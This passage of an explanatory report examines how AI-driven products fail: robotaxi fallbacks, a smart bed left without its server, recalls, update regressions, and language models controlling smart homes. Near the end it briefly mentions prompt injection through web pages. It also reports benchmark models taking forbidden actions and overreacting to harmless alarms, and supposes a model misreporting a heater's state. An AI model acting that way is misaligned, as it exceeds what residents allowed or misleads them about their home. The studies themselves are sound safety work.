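Some experts first suspected that the blackout had knocked out the mobile phone network and cut the cars off from the remote workers. Waymo instead blamed the backlog of requests. Smith had considered both explanations, and added that sorting requests badly can make delays longer than a shortage of workers alone would. Pictures from that night show some robotaxis blocking others. A car with no room to move can't act on a worker's advice, so the order in which workers answer requests can matter as much as how fast they answer.

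### How the queue grows

Suppose 500 cars share a team of remote workers who can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, so the workers are busy less than half the time. In a blackout each car sends five requests an hour, for a total of 2,500, and the backlog grows by 1,300 an hour. At that rate, a car that sent a request an hour into the blackout would wait 65 minutes for an answer (1,300 ÷ 1,200 hours).

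In practice the growth would slow down, because a car that is waiting at one intersection doesn't reach the next one and ask again. If *W* cars are waiting, the backlog grows each hour by

5 × (500 − *W*) − 1,200 = 1,300 − 5*W*.

This reaches zero when *W* is 260. More than half the fleet is then stopped in the road at any moment, and each request takes about 13 minutes (260 ÷ 1,200 hours). The queue grows quickly, reaching about 240 cars after the first half hour.

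The team can keep up with as many as 2.4 requests per car per hour, so an outage that raises the rate from one to two would cause little delay, and the company might conclude that its system can cope with blackouts. Fleet size matters too. If the company had only 100 cars, five requests from each would total just 500 an hour. A check that works well early in deployment can therefore fail a few years later because the fleet has grown, even if the cars themselves have not changed.

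Doubling the team's capacity to 2,400 answers an hour would leave only about 20 cars waiting, for half a minute each. The company could instead notify its cars that the whole district has lost power, so that they need to send fewer requests. If each car sent two an hour, the original team could keep up. Waymo has since added a warning of this kind.

Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation for the real fleet. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employs 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide and says it can add more when demand rises. But according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars in operation at a city hearing in March 2026.

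### Beds without a server

Eight Sleep sells a mattress cover that warms or cools the sleeper and an adjustable base that can raise the upper body. A learned model called Autopilot changes the temperature and position as it detects different phases of sleep. It depends on servers rented from Amazon Web Services. At about 3 am Eastern time on 20 October 2025, a group of Amazon's servers failed, and owners lost control of their beds.

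During the AWS outage, Eight Sleep beds stayed at their previous settings, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*. T3's *Eight Sleep finally adds ‘outage mode’ following AWS smart bed problems* reports that one owner compared the heat to a sauna's. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* describes people stuck sitting up and a woman who had to unplug her bed. These accounts come largely from owners' posts online and don't establish how many beds became too hot, or how hot they got.

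Some news stories said that beds had heated up uncontrollably, but a bed that was only holding its setting could have felt much the same. If Autopilot had warmed a bed for the start of the night and lost the server before it was due to cool it an hour later, the sleeper would have kept getting hotter.

Eight Sleep's app had no offline mode, so when the company's servers failed while customers were asleep, beds kept their last setting, whether or not an engineer had chosen that fallback. Keeping the last setting is reasonable for a room thermostat, since a room can stay at 19 °C for days without hurting anyone, but a warm bed may be pleasant for only half an hour. A maximum temperature would limit how hot the bed gets but not how long it stays hot, and a sleeping or frail person may not react in time.

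One product may need different fallbacks for different functions. A timer inside the bed could slowly return it to a neutral temperature after ten minutes without contact from the server. Flattening the base automatically would be risky, because it could trap a hand or harm someone who has to sleep upright for medical reasons. It is probably better for the base to stay still and have a button to move it.

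Two days after the outage, Eight Sleep announced an offline mode. *Making the Pod outage-proof* explains that the app can now connect directly to the bed by Bluetooth, so owners can change the temperature, flatten the base or switch the bed off. Autopilot stays off, because without the servers it cannot reliably detect sleep phases and so cannot "safely make automated adjustments". Offline mode therefore helps only owners who are awake enough to open the app. It was designed to start automatically after five minutes if the home's Wi-Fi fails, but Eight Sleep's staff have to enable it if the cloud fails.

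### One cause, many devices

The San Francisco blackout darkened traffic signals, which created a backlog of requests to Waymo's remote workers. It also cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities, so the company had begun calling cars back to the depot at about 3 pm, two hours before the backlog formed. An earthquake could also break phone networks and block roads. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake.

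Average reliability doesn't capture this danger. Suppose each of 800 cars is stuck 1 percent of the time. If the cars get stuck independently, about eight will be stuck at any moment, and hardly ever more than 20. If they all depend on one server that is down 1 percent of the time, usually none will be stuck, but for about 88 hours a year all 800 will be. A city can easily work around eight stationary cars but not 800, yet an engineer who studies one car at a time would measure the same 1 percent in both cases.

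On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The police suspected a system failure. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the failure triggered safety stops, that some passengers were stranded on an expressway and that there were minor collisions. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that a man named Lu spent nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road with trucks speeding past on both sides. He couldn't get through on the car's emergency line. The police said nobody was injured.

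Cars across a fleet can also run short of charge. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026.

A fallback that is safe in any one home can be dangerous when many homes use it at once. Suppose the heater's occupancy model ran in the cloud, and each heater switched to full power whenever it lost contact, so that nobody froze. If the server failed on a cold night, a million 1,500-watt heaters could together draw 1.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The sudden extra demand might cause a blackout, leaving every heater without power. Giving each heater a random delay of up to half an hour would spread out the increase, but an engineer would think of this only by considering all the heaters together.

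### The car that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. It then pulled forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, with the woman trapped underneath.

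Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car's software made an emergency stop after more severe collisions. After some less severe ones, it moved the car to the outermost lane and stopped there, away from moving traffic. The software classified this collision as a side impact, which called for the second response.

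The choice between these responses depended on which part of the car had been hit. The software worked this out from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and the tracking data placed her beside the car when she was actually in front of it. The software therefore recorded a side impact and chose the milder response. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it started driving to find a better place to stop.

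A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but neither identified nor tracked them. A different safeguard finally stopped the car. Her body was resisting the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the software interpreted the mismatch as a malfunction. Without that safeguard, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). The wheel sensors helped because they didn't depend on the tracking data that had caused the collision software's error.

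Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the narrow sense. The designers had not planned for a case where the sensors lost track of a person who was under the car, and some Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such a crash. Koopman replies that the car didn't need to. It had recently been tracking a pedestrian, it had hit something, and the pedestrian had disappeared. In his view, it should therefore have stayed still until a remote worker had looked. Instead, it started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote workers connected within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over.

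Exponent doubts that a reasonable human driver could have avoided the first impact, while Koopman stresses that the car could have avoided it by braking as soon as the woman entered its lane. They agree more about the second movement, both concluding that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because their collision software might wrongly move them to the roadside after a crash, according to the federal notice reproduced in *Cruise Llc*. Only one car had been in this situation, but the others had the same software.

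### Safe in some circumstances

When a self-driving car can't continue its trip, it should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Whether such a stop is the safest option depends on where the car is and what has just happened. Waiting for a remote worker would have protected the woman under the Cruise car, but Waymo's cars blocked the streets while they waited for remote workers.

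| Fallback | A case where it is safe | A case where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and stay there | Someone is under the car | The car blocks an ambulance or stands on an expressway |
| Move to the roadside | Another car has scraped the door | Someone is under the car |
| Keep the last setting | A thermostat is at 19 °C | A bed is at a temperature meant for half an hour |
| Switch off | A blanket covers the heater | Someone is asleep in a freezing room |

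Having several fallbacks solves only part of the problem, because the product must still select the right one, often when its sensors are least reliable. Cruise's car had a suitable response available but selected the wrong one. A product with a single fallback can't make that mistake, but it will use that fallback even when it doesn't suit the situation.

Designers can reduce this conflict by basing the choice on simple facts that don't depend on the learned model. For example, a car that has just detected an impact could stay still until a person has checked it. A car that has detected no impact and has waited two minutes for an answer could pull over to the nearest clear kerb. A backlog would not disable the second rule, because it doesn't need a remote worker. The first rule still does, so if an earthquake caused many minor collisions, those cars would all join the same queue, and workers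 would have to answer them before cars that only needed help crossing a dark intersection.

### Whether the caution prevented something worse

Waymo's supporters can argue that a blocked street is usually less harmful than a crash in the middle of a dark intersection. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes the confirmation check as a difficult choice between playing it safe and keeping traffic moving. The check had a real purpose, because treating a dark signal as a four-way stop is wrong if a police officer is directing traffic, as officers were at some intersections that night. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis partly because they had trouble at intersections where people direct traffic by hand, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

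The evidence published so far can't show whether the caution did more good than harm. KQED reports that Waymo told city officials its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark intersections without incident. If the crossings were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the incident rate below about one in 2,300. But some of the cars may have crossed only after a remote worker confirmed that it was safe, so the figure doesn't measure how well they would have done alone. Waymo also reports 88 percent fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers have. That comparison covers its driving in general, and crash statistics don't include harm from delays, such as a patient waiting an extra 40 minutes for an ambulance.

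For a better test, Waymo could record what the car intended to do at each request, what the worker advised and how long the answer took. Engineers could then simulate what would have happened if the car had gone ahead without an answer. Suppose the invented fleet of 500 cars makes 2,500 requests an hour. If one intended move in 500 was dangerous, letting all the cars proceed would cause about five dangerous moves an hour, and a long wait might well be justified. If only one in 50,000 was dangerous, there would be one every 20 hours, and it would be hard to justify leaving half the fleet standing in the road.

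The harm caused by waiting depends on how long each car stood still and what it blocked. SFMTA wants companies to give local authorities the number, duration and location of such stops. The city could then compare them with the routes of ambulances, fire engines and buses. Waymo at first claimed that even the number was confidential, but later released the total. San Francisco still had no access to the durations and locations when the agencies replied in February 2026.

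Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre also had a sensible purpose, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos that appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the stopped robotaxis from behind. To judge the manoeuvre, investigators would need to examine every collision after which a Cruise car pulled over and check how often the software misjudged the point of impact. They could then simulate how often another vehicle would have hit the car if it had stayed where it was.

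Eight Sleep could start by comparing the beds' temperature records from the night of the outage with those from an ordinary night, to find out how long each bed stayed warmer than Autopilot would have kept it. It could also use the same records to simulate two alternatives, switching off at once and returning slowly to a neutral temperature, and count how many sleepers would have become too hot or too cold under each.

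## Can updates and field data repair rare failures in time?

Eight Sleep could announce an offline mode within two days because its customers noticed the outage at once and complained online. A failure that affects one home at a time is harder to spot, and the maker can't fix it until it learns of it.

### Nest Protect

In November 2013 Nest began selling Nest Protect, a connected smoke and carbon monoxide alarm. If it went off during cooking, the owner could silence it by waving an arm from 0.6 to 2.4 metres away, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nest Labs Suspends Sale of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Detector*, and so had less reason to unplug it. But in early 2014 Nest's laboratory tests showed that the software could mistake other movements for a wave. Nest told customers that this could delay the alarm in a fire. The company described the software only as an algorithm, so it may or may not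 have included a learned model.

On 3 April 2014 Nest stopped selling the alarm and said it would switch off the wave feature over the network within 24 hours. In a letter reproduced in iMore's *Nest halts sales of Nest Protect smoke alarm over safety issue*, chief executive Tony Fadell told owners of offline alarms to connect them immediately or, if they had no Wi-Fi, to stop using them and claim a refund. The formal recall of about 440,000 alarms followed on 21 May, and CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) mentions no reports of incidents, injuries or damage. The regulator's technicians had spent a few weeks checking Nest's remedy, as Time's *Nest's Smoke Detector 'Recall' Doesn't Mean You Need to Send Yours Back* explains, but connected alarms already had it.

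Ordinary recalls reach far fewer products. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65 percent for 865 CPSC cases, including goods still with manufacturers and shops. For children's products already in homes, Kids In Danger's *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed in the Children's Product Recall* (2024) puts the rate at 22 percent. At that rate, about 343,000 of the 440,000 alarms would have remained faulty, though smoke alarm owners might respond better than owners of children's products.

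Nest could not remotely disable the feature on alarms that were offline. It announced that it had disabled the feature "on all Nest Protects", but the same page explained how owners of offline alarms could connect them. If one alarm in 20 was offline, 22,000 still had the fault.

Switching the feature off was also much easier than repairing it. Fadell expected a repair to take at least two or three months, including approval from safety agencies in three countries. Sales resumed in June without the wave, and Nest still had no fix, according to Technologizer's *Nest's Nest Protect Smoke Detector Is Back on Sale* (2014). September's major update didn't include the feature either, as The Next Web's *Nest Protect updates bring new Pathlight controls and Steam Check* (2014) reports. Nest could remove the wave without making the alarm useless because owners could still silence early warnings by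 pressing a button. A heater maker could similarly switch off the occupancy model and leave an ordinary thermostat running, but a driverless taxi can't work without its learned models.

Nest was already collecting data from alarms in homes, and BGR's *Nest Protect Is Back On Sale, Now Cheaper Than Ever* describes statistics that Nest published that June. But laboratory testing revealed the fault before customers did, and a rough estimate shows why. The alarm had been on sale for 139 days. If sales were steady, 440,000 alarms had been in homes for an average of about 70 days, or 84,000 alarm-years in total. Suppose one alarm in 500 meets a real fire each year, and movement delays the warning in one fire in 50. There would then have been about 170 fires and three delayed warnings. To find the fault, somebody in one of those three homes would have had to suspect the wave feature.

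Testing only partly succeeded in this case, because the alarm had met the UL 217 standard before it went on sale. Nest found the fault by continuing to test the alarm while selling it.

### How long a failure stays hidden

Suppose a million heaters each have a one-in-ten-million chance per day of leaving someone dangerously cold, and owners report one failure in ten. With *N* devices, a daily failure chance *p* and a reported share *r*, the average wait for the first report is

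*T* = 1 / (*N* × *p* × *r*) = 1 / (1,000,000 × 0.0000001 × 0.1) = 100 days.

A heater somewhere fails every ten days, so about ten failures have occurred by then. The wait could easily be longer, and there is a 5 percent chance that it exceeds 300 days.

| Devices | Share of failures reported | Average wait for first report | Average failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 27 years | 10 |
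| 1 million | 1 in 10 | 100 days | 10 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 | 10 days | 10 |
| 1 million, with automatic logging | 9 in 10 | 11 days | 1.1 |
| 1 million, with a failure few people notice | 1 in 1,000 | 27 years | 1,000 |

A larger fleet brings the first report sooner but doesn't reduce the number of people harmed before it arrives. That number is 1/*r*, so only better reporting lowers it.

One complaint about a cold bedroom probably won't persuade a company that its model is at fault. If engineers need *m* reports to recognise a pattern, and another *D* days to get a correction into homes, the average number of failures is

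*m*/*r* + *N* × *p* × *D*.

If the company needs three reports to recognise the problem and 90 days to repair it, a million heaters fail about 39 times in roughly 13 months, with 30 failures before the third report and 9 during the repair. Ten million heaters fail 120 times, because the larger fleet has 90 failures during the repair. Automatic logging cuts the million-heater total to about 12. If the company also switches the model off within a day of recognising the problem, as Nest did with its wave feature, the total falls to between three and four.

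### What logs miss

Logging works well for failures that a device can detect, such as a flat battery or an overheated surface. When the occupancy model misses someone sleeping under a duvet, the log contains an ordinary entry showing an empty room and the heater off. A smoke alarm that fails to sound may leave no entry, and the person best placed to report the failure may die in the fire.

Later readings can sometimes reveal an error that went unnoticed. If the heater classifies a bedroom as empty all night, but at 7 am a warm shape first appears in the bed rather than at the door, someone was probably there all along. Engineers could search a million heaters' logs for that pattern without waiting for complaints, if owners agreed to share such intimate data.

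*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same way of checking a self-driving car's safety monitor, by comparing its decisions with what happened next. The check is harder when the monitor intervenes. If the car brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it.

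Salako and Muhammad also show that logs need to separate missed dangers from false alarms. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts with a few beliefs that an assessor can defend and calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the data. In one example, a classifier makes a single error after about 900 billion correct decisions. Restoring 95 percent confidence in it requires about 10 billion more correct decisions if the type of error is ignored, but about 10 trillion if it is taken into account. An assessor whose log lacks this detail can still be cautious by repeating the calculation for every possible mix of errors and using the worst result.

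### Corrections that cause new faults

In December 2015 Nest sent its thermostats an update with a bug that drained their batteries. *New York Times* writer Nick Bilton woke up in a cold house, according to Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016). Nest co-founder Matt Rogers said the bug "didn't show up for about two weeks", quoted in AppleInsider's *Software bug shuts down Nest thermostats, turns off heating for unlucky customers*. Nest could not repair dead thermostats over the network, so owners had to restart them by hand.

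Retraining a learned model can break it in less obvious ways. Researchers call it a "negative flip" when the new version gets a case wrong that the old one got right. Average accuracy can hide these errors, as it can when a model is shrunk. In an example from *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025), two updates have the same net effect on accuracy, but one causes three times as many negative flips as the other.

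Negative flips can occur even when engineers only want to add new categories to a model. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) examines this problem in image classifiers. A classifier's margin is the gap between its score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one. New categories can shrink the margins of old ones, so that a slight change in the model can flip an answer. Engineers can train the new version to keep the old margins, but it may then learn the new categories less well. A heater maker that taught its model to recognise dogs would face a trade-off between recognising dogs well and still recognising people reliably.

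Suppose the maker retrains the occupancy model on recordings of people under duvets, and the new version avoids nine-tenths of the old failures. But once in every 5 million heater-nights, it overlooks someone with an electric blanket. Failures across a million heaters rise from 0.1 to 0.21 a day, so the update has about doubled the harm. By the 3/*n* rule, the maker would need 15 million nights without a failure to rule out a new fault that frequent, which would take 41 years with 1,000 test heaters. The maker can at least test each new version on every recording that the old version got right, and refuse to release it if it fails on any dangerous one.

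A new version also makes earlier evidence less relevant. Salako and Muhammad warn that their results hold only between significant updates. If a million heaters run for a month without a failure, they provide 30 million heater-nights of evidence, which puts the failure rate below one in 10 million. If the company releases a new model every week, each version provides only 7 million heater-nights, which puts the rate below about four in 10 million. Releasing many small improvements, as Brockman advises, may make each change less surprising, but it leaves less time to learn how safe each version is.

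Old evidence still has some value if there are good reasons to think that the change did no harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions with the same software. In their example, which assumes 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of more winter scenarios levels off. They leave software updates to future work. After an update, the maker would have to justify its confidence that the new version is no worse, and negative flips make that difficult.

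### Staged release and rollback

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a small share of devices first and watching for problems before sending it to the rest. If problems appear, the company can roll back to the previous version. Google releases Nest Protect updates gradually, and they usually take a few weeks to reach every alarm.

Suppose a company has a million heaters in use, and an update disables one in 200 of them after two weeks. If the company tries the update on 10,000 heaters and waits three weeks, 50 fail and the other 990,000 never receive it. If it waits only three days before updating the rest, 5,000 fail. Each stage must therefore last longer than the fault takes to appear, but nobody knows that time beforehand. A small first stage will also usually miss very rare failures. With 10,000 heaters, a fault that occurs once in 10 million heater-nights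 would appear about once in 1,000 nights.

When an update repairs a dangerous fault, releasing it in stages leaves the fault active in every home that has not yet received it. If the product is safe without the faulty feature, the maker can reduce this risk by switching the feature off everywhere at once and releasing its replacement in stages.

A device can roll back an update only if it still works and either has the old version in memory or can download it. Keeping the old version takes up memory, which is scarce on a small chip. The device should also be able to restore the old version by itself if the new one fails to start, because a faulty update may break the connection. Even a successful rollback brings back any fault the update was meant to correct.

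### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Updates can change a safety function that a laboratory has already certified. Google's list gives Nest Protect's approved smoke sensitivity as 1.89 percent obscuration per foot at launch and 2.02 percent after the September 2014 update. The same update used a humidity sensor to avoid up to half of the false alarms caused by steam, according to Android Central's *Nest Protect 2.0 update brings improved pathlight, steam check, and CO levels*. The change was useful, but someone still had to check the new version.

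The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get such changes approved in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company's application can include a plan that describes future changes to its AI software, their possible effects, and how the company will develop, test and release them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company doesn't need a new application for each change. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) stresses that the company must follow the plan exactly. The device's intended use must also stay the same, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). JD Supra's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* notes that the guidance covers changes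 the software makes automatically as well as those engineers make.

A heater maker could write a similar plan. It might allow engineers to retrain the occupancy model on new bedroom recordings. Before wider release, each version would have to pass 300 tests with duvets it wasn't trained on, get right every dangerous case that the old version got right, and run in 10,000 homes for a month. The plan wouldn't cover using the model to detect falls. The maker could write the rule about new recordings without foreseeing the problem with duvets, but the plan would be only as good as its tests. American heater makers also have no approval application to attach such a plan to, since their products don't need federal approval before sale.

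### Models that keep learning

With continual learning, a product can keep retraining its model as conditions change, without engineers first having to notice a problem. Marinova, Pandey and colleagues tested a version of this for devices too small to train a model themselves (*Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts*, March 2026). The device examines images in batches of 64 and sends the most suspicious ones to a nearby server. The server retrains the model on these and older images, so that it doesn't forget earlier conditions. The server also compares the latest batch with the previous one, and sends the new model to the device only if the two differ significantly.

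The researchers tested this on two public image collections, not on devices in homes. In one, the model had to find pictures of cats, which made up 7 percent of the images, while the researchers added and removed simulated fog, frost, noise or brightness. There were 54 shifts in 755 batches. The server detected 39 and raised 35 false alarms, so it sent the device 74 new models. In the other collection, it detected 51 of 73 shifts and raised 47 false alarms. The device did almost as well as one that received a new model after every batch, and much better than one that never received one.

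These results are promising for saving battery power and network traffic, but the missed shifts matter more for safety. After a missed shift, the device uses an out-of-date model to choose which images to send, and poor choices can make the next version worse. The device in the study sent every image that scored at least 0.25 for its target, and at least 15 images per batch. If the heater looked for people in this way, an image of someone asleep under a duvet that scored 0.2 for "occupied" might never reach the server.

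Marinova and colleagues also assume that the server receives correct labels in time, for example from people who check the images. A heater could record a label when its owner switches it back on, but an owner who is asleep or too frail to reach the controls provides none. Most labels would then come from the people the model endangers least. Every retraining also creates a new version of the model, and nobody is likely to check 74 versions by hand, though the heater's 90 °C switch would not need rechecking.

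### When learning in the field works best

The strongest argument for learning from customers is that some questions can't practically be answered any other way, because no laboratory can match the variety of a million homes or the number of nights they use the heater. If releasing the heater in stages keeps the expected harm small, the benefits lost during years of extra testing could outweigh the injuries that testing prevents.

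Civil aviation has long relied on failure-free service to build confidence in an aircraft type. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests can't show that a type will be safe for its whole working life. They only need to justify confidence in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they justify confidence in the next six with a larger fleet.

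Early use is especially good at exposing products that are much worse than expected. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, while the other 10 percent have one in 100 flights. The risk on a new model's first flight is then about one in 1,000, almost entirely because it might be one of the bad ones. A bad model would have only a 0.004 percent chance of completing 1,000 flights without an accident, so after 1,000 safe flights the risk on the next one falls to about 1.5 in 10 million.

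Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this into a rule for how quickly a fleet can grow. Let *P* be the probability, before release, that the product has no dangerous fault at all. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty product would have got through its past use without an accident. The probability of getting through *k* times as much future use is then

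(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k*+1)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*).

Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. With *P* = 0.92 and *k* = 5, that result is about 95 percent. A company with an initial confidence of 0.92 could run 10,000 heaters for 60 nights, then 50,000 for the next 60 and 300,000 for the 60 after that. At each step, it would have at least 95 percent confidence that the next one will be free of accidents.

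A steadily growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. Its total use grows with the square of time, so *k* = 5 lasts only √6 − 1 ≈ 1.45 times as long as the safe period so far. After one safe year, the company can be confident about the next year and five months, not the next five years.

Few people would be 92 percent sure that a learned occupancy model has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues don't expect such confidence in self-driving cars for the general public either, and they apply the simple version only to early trials of those cars. A heater with the duvet fault would have a 70 percent chance of getting through the first two steps without a failure, and would then fail about twice in the third. Staged release will have worked well if somebody notices those two failures. Otherwise, the company will count those nights as safe and expand further.

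Past use must also resemble future use. A summer trial can't show how heaters behave in freezing bedrooms, however many homes take part. In the earlier example of a cold week, a million heaters made 50,000 dangerous errors a day. The company would learn of the problem on the first morning, but thousands of people might already have been harmed. Learning in the field suits failures that happen one at a time, do limited damage and leave evidence. When failures strike many homes on the same night, even a perfect update would arrive too late, so the product needs a safeguard that works before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

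The company must also be willing to keep sending repairs. Google promises Nest devices security updates for at least five years from the day a model first goes on sale, so someone who buys one four years later may get only one year of updates. European law will soon set a similar minimum for most connected products. Google has stopped making the Nest Protect alarm but says existing ones will receive updates until they expire. The most recent update Google lists for the first-generation model dates from February 2018.

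Google ended support for the early Nest thermostats, released from 2011 to 2014, on 25 October 2025. They still control the heating but no longer receive updates, and the emergency shut-off that linked them to Nest Protect alarms has stopped working. Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)* says they will continue to send diagnostic logs, so the company can still collect evidence of faults it no longer repairs.

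## Do language models cope better with unfamiliar situations at home?

The heater's occupancy model has to miss people under duvets before an update can correct the error. Large language models already contain much knowledge about duvets, toddlers and burning oil because developers train them on enormous amounts of text, and many also accept images. Supporters expect these models to cope with situations that no heater company thought to test.

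A language model can also draw on more evidence. Suppose the infrared sensor picks up a faint patch of warmth at 11 pm, and the occupancy model, which has no other input, classifies the room as empty. A language model connected to the whole home could also use the fact that the bedroom light went off 20 minutes ago, no door has opened since, and a phone is charging beside the bed. It could then infer, without a better sensor, that someone is almost certainly in the room.

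Sceptics argue that much more can go wrong with a language model. The occupancy model can make only two kinds of mistake, switching off when someone is there and running when nobody is. The largest simulated home in *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and four universities, has 135 devices. Even if each had only two settings, there would be about 4 × 10⁴⁰ combinations, and a test suite could cover only a tiny fraction of them. A language model can also misinterpret a request and act on it, or report that the heater is off when it is still on.

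### From a request to a command

Suppose the owner says from bed, "Make it a bit warmer in here." Software sends the request to the model with a list of the home's devices and the commands each one accepts. The model may first request more information, such as which room the owner is in and how warm it is. It then outputs a command that names a device, an operation and a value in a fixed format, such as "bedroom heater, set target, 21 °C". Ordinary software passes this to the heater and reads back the result.

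*SMH-Bench* writes the step as

*H*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*H*ₜ, *a*),

where *H*ₜ is the state of every device before the command *a*, and *T* gives the state afterwards. To pass a control task, the model must bring about the requested change and leave every other device as it was. The simulator rejects any operation that a device doesn't have and any value outside its range. A command to heat the bedroom to 60 °C would therefore fail, but one to heat an infant's bedroom to 28 °C might go through.

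Permissions restrict which devices and functions the model can reach. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) connected language models to a working installation of Home Assistant, an open-source program for running smart homes. The models could use only a chosen set of tools, with a temporary access token that the owner could cancel at any time. When the researchers asked for information from a restricted part of the system, the model tried the tools it had but could not retrieve it. The researchers also kept critical devices out of the test home. Permissions are more important because a message or web page that the model reads may contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

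The last layer is the fixed limits inside the device, such as the heater's 90 °C switch, which works the same way whoever or whatever gives the commands. But none of these layers would stop a command to switch the heater off on a freezing night, because the command is valid, the owner has allowed it, and it breaks no temperature limit.

The final check is easy to do badly, because a server's record that it sent the command, or that the heater received it, doesn't prove that the heater switched off. A drop in power use from 1,500 watts to almost nothing is much better evidence.

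### Alarms with several possible causes

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put six models in charge of a simulated house with networked devices, cameras and a wheeled robot. Each of the 20 tasks begins with an alert or a message from a resident. A smoke alarm can mean overheating oil, a pan fire, ordinary cooking or a faulty sensor. The danger grows while the model investigates, and overheating oil catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm unless the stove is turned off first.

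Each model attempted every task twice. The overall score gives equal weight to five groups of tasks, one of which covers smoke and leak alarms.

| Model | Overall score | Score on smoke and leak alarms | Real dangers handled correctly, of 6 | Harmless alarms handled correctly, of 8 | Typical time to first intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% | 43% | 6 | 0 | 0.5 s |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 51.4% | 57% | 6 | 2 | 0.7 s |
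| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.2% | 64% | 6 | 3 | 22.7 s |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9% | 64% | 1 | 8 | 16.9 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39.0% | 29% | 4 | 0 | 0.6 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.0% | 29% | 4 | 0 | 24.8 s |

Across all the tasks, 122 of the 240 runs failed. Models took a forbidden action in 42 of these and missed a required one in 16, which ElMallah and colleagues describe as a pattern of overreaction.

Astra and Gemma failed in opposite ways. Astra switched off the stove or the water main in all 14 runs with a smoke or leak alarm, typically after half a second and almost always before looking at an image. A relay wired to the alarm would have taken the same first action. Gemma passed all eight runs with harmless alarms and intervened in only one of them, but it never shut off the water during the real leak and made only one of the 20 emergency calls required across all its runs in the house.

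The benchmark counts overreacting to a harmless alarm and missing a real danger as one failure each, so Gemma gets the higher score on alarms. Most people would still rather have Astra. Suppose there are *R* harmless alarms for every real danger, and a miss is *M* times as bad as an overreaction. If each overreaction counts as one unit of harm, then for each real danger Astra's overreactions do *R* units of harm and Gemma's misses do 5*M*/6, so Astra is the better choice if *M* is above 1.2*R*. With 100 harmless alarms for each real danger, a missed fire or leak would have to be more than 120 times as bad as a stove or tap shut off needlessly, which seems very likely for a fire.

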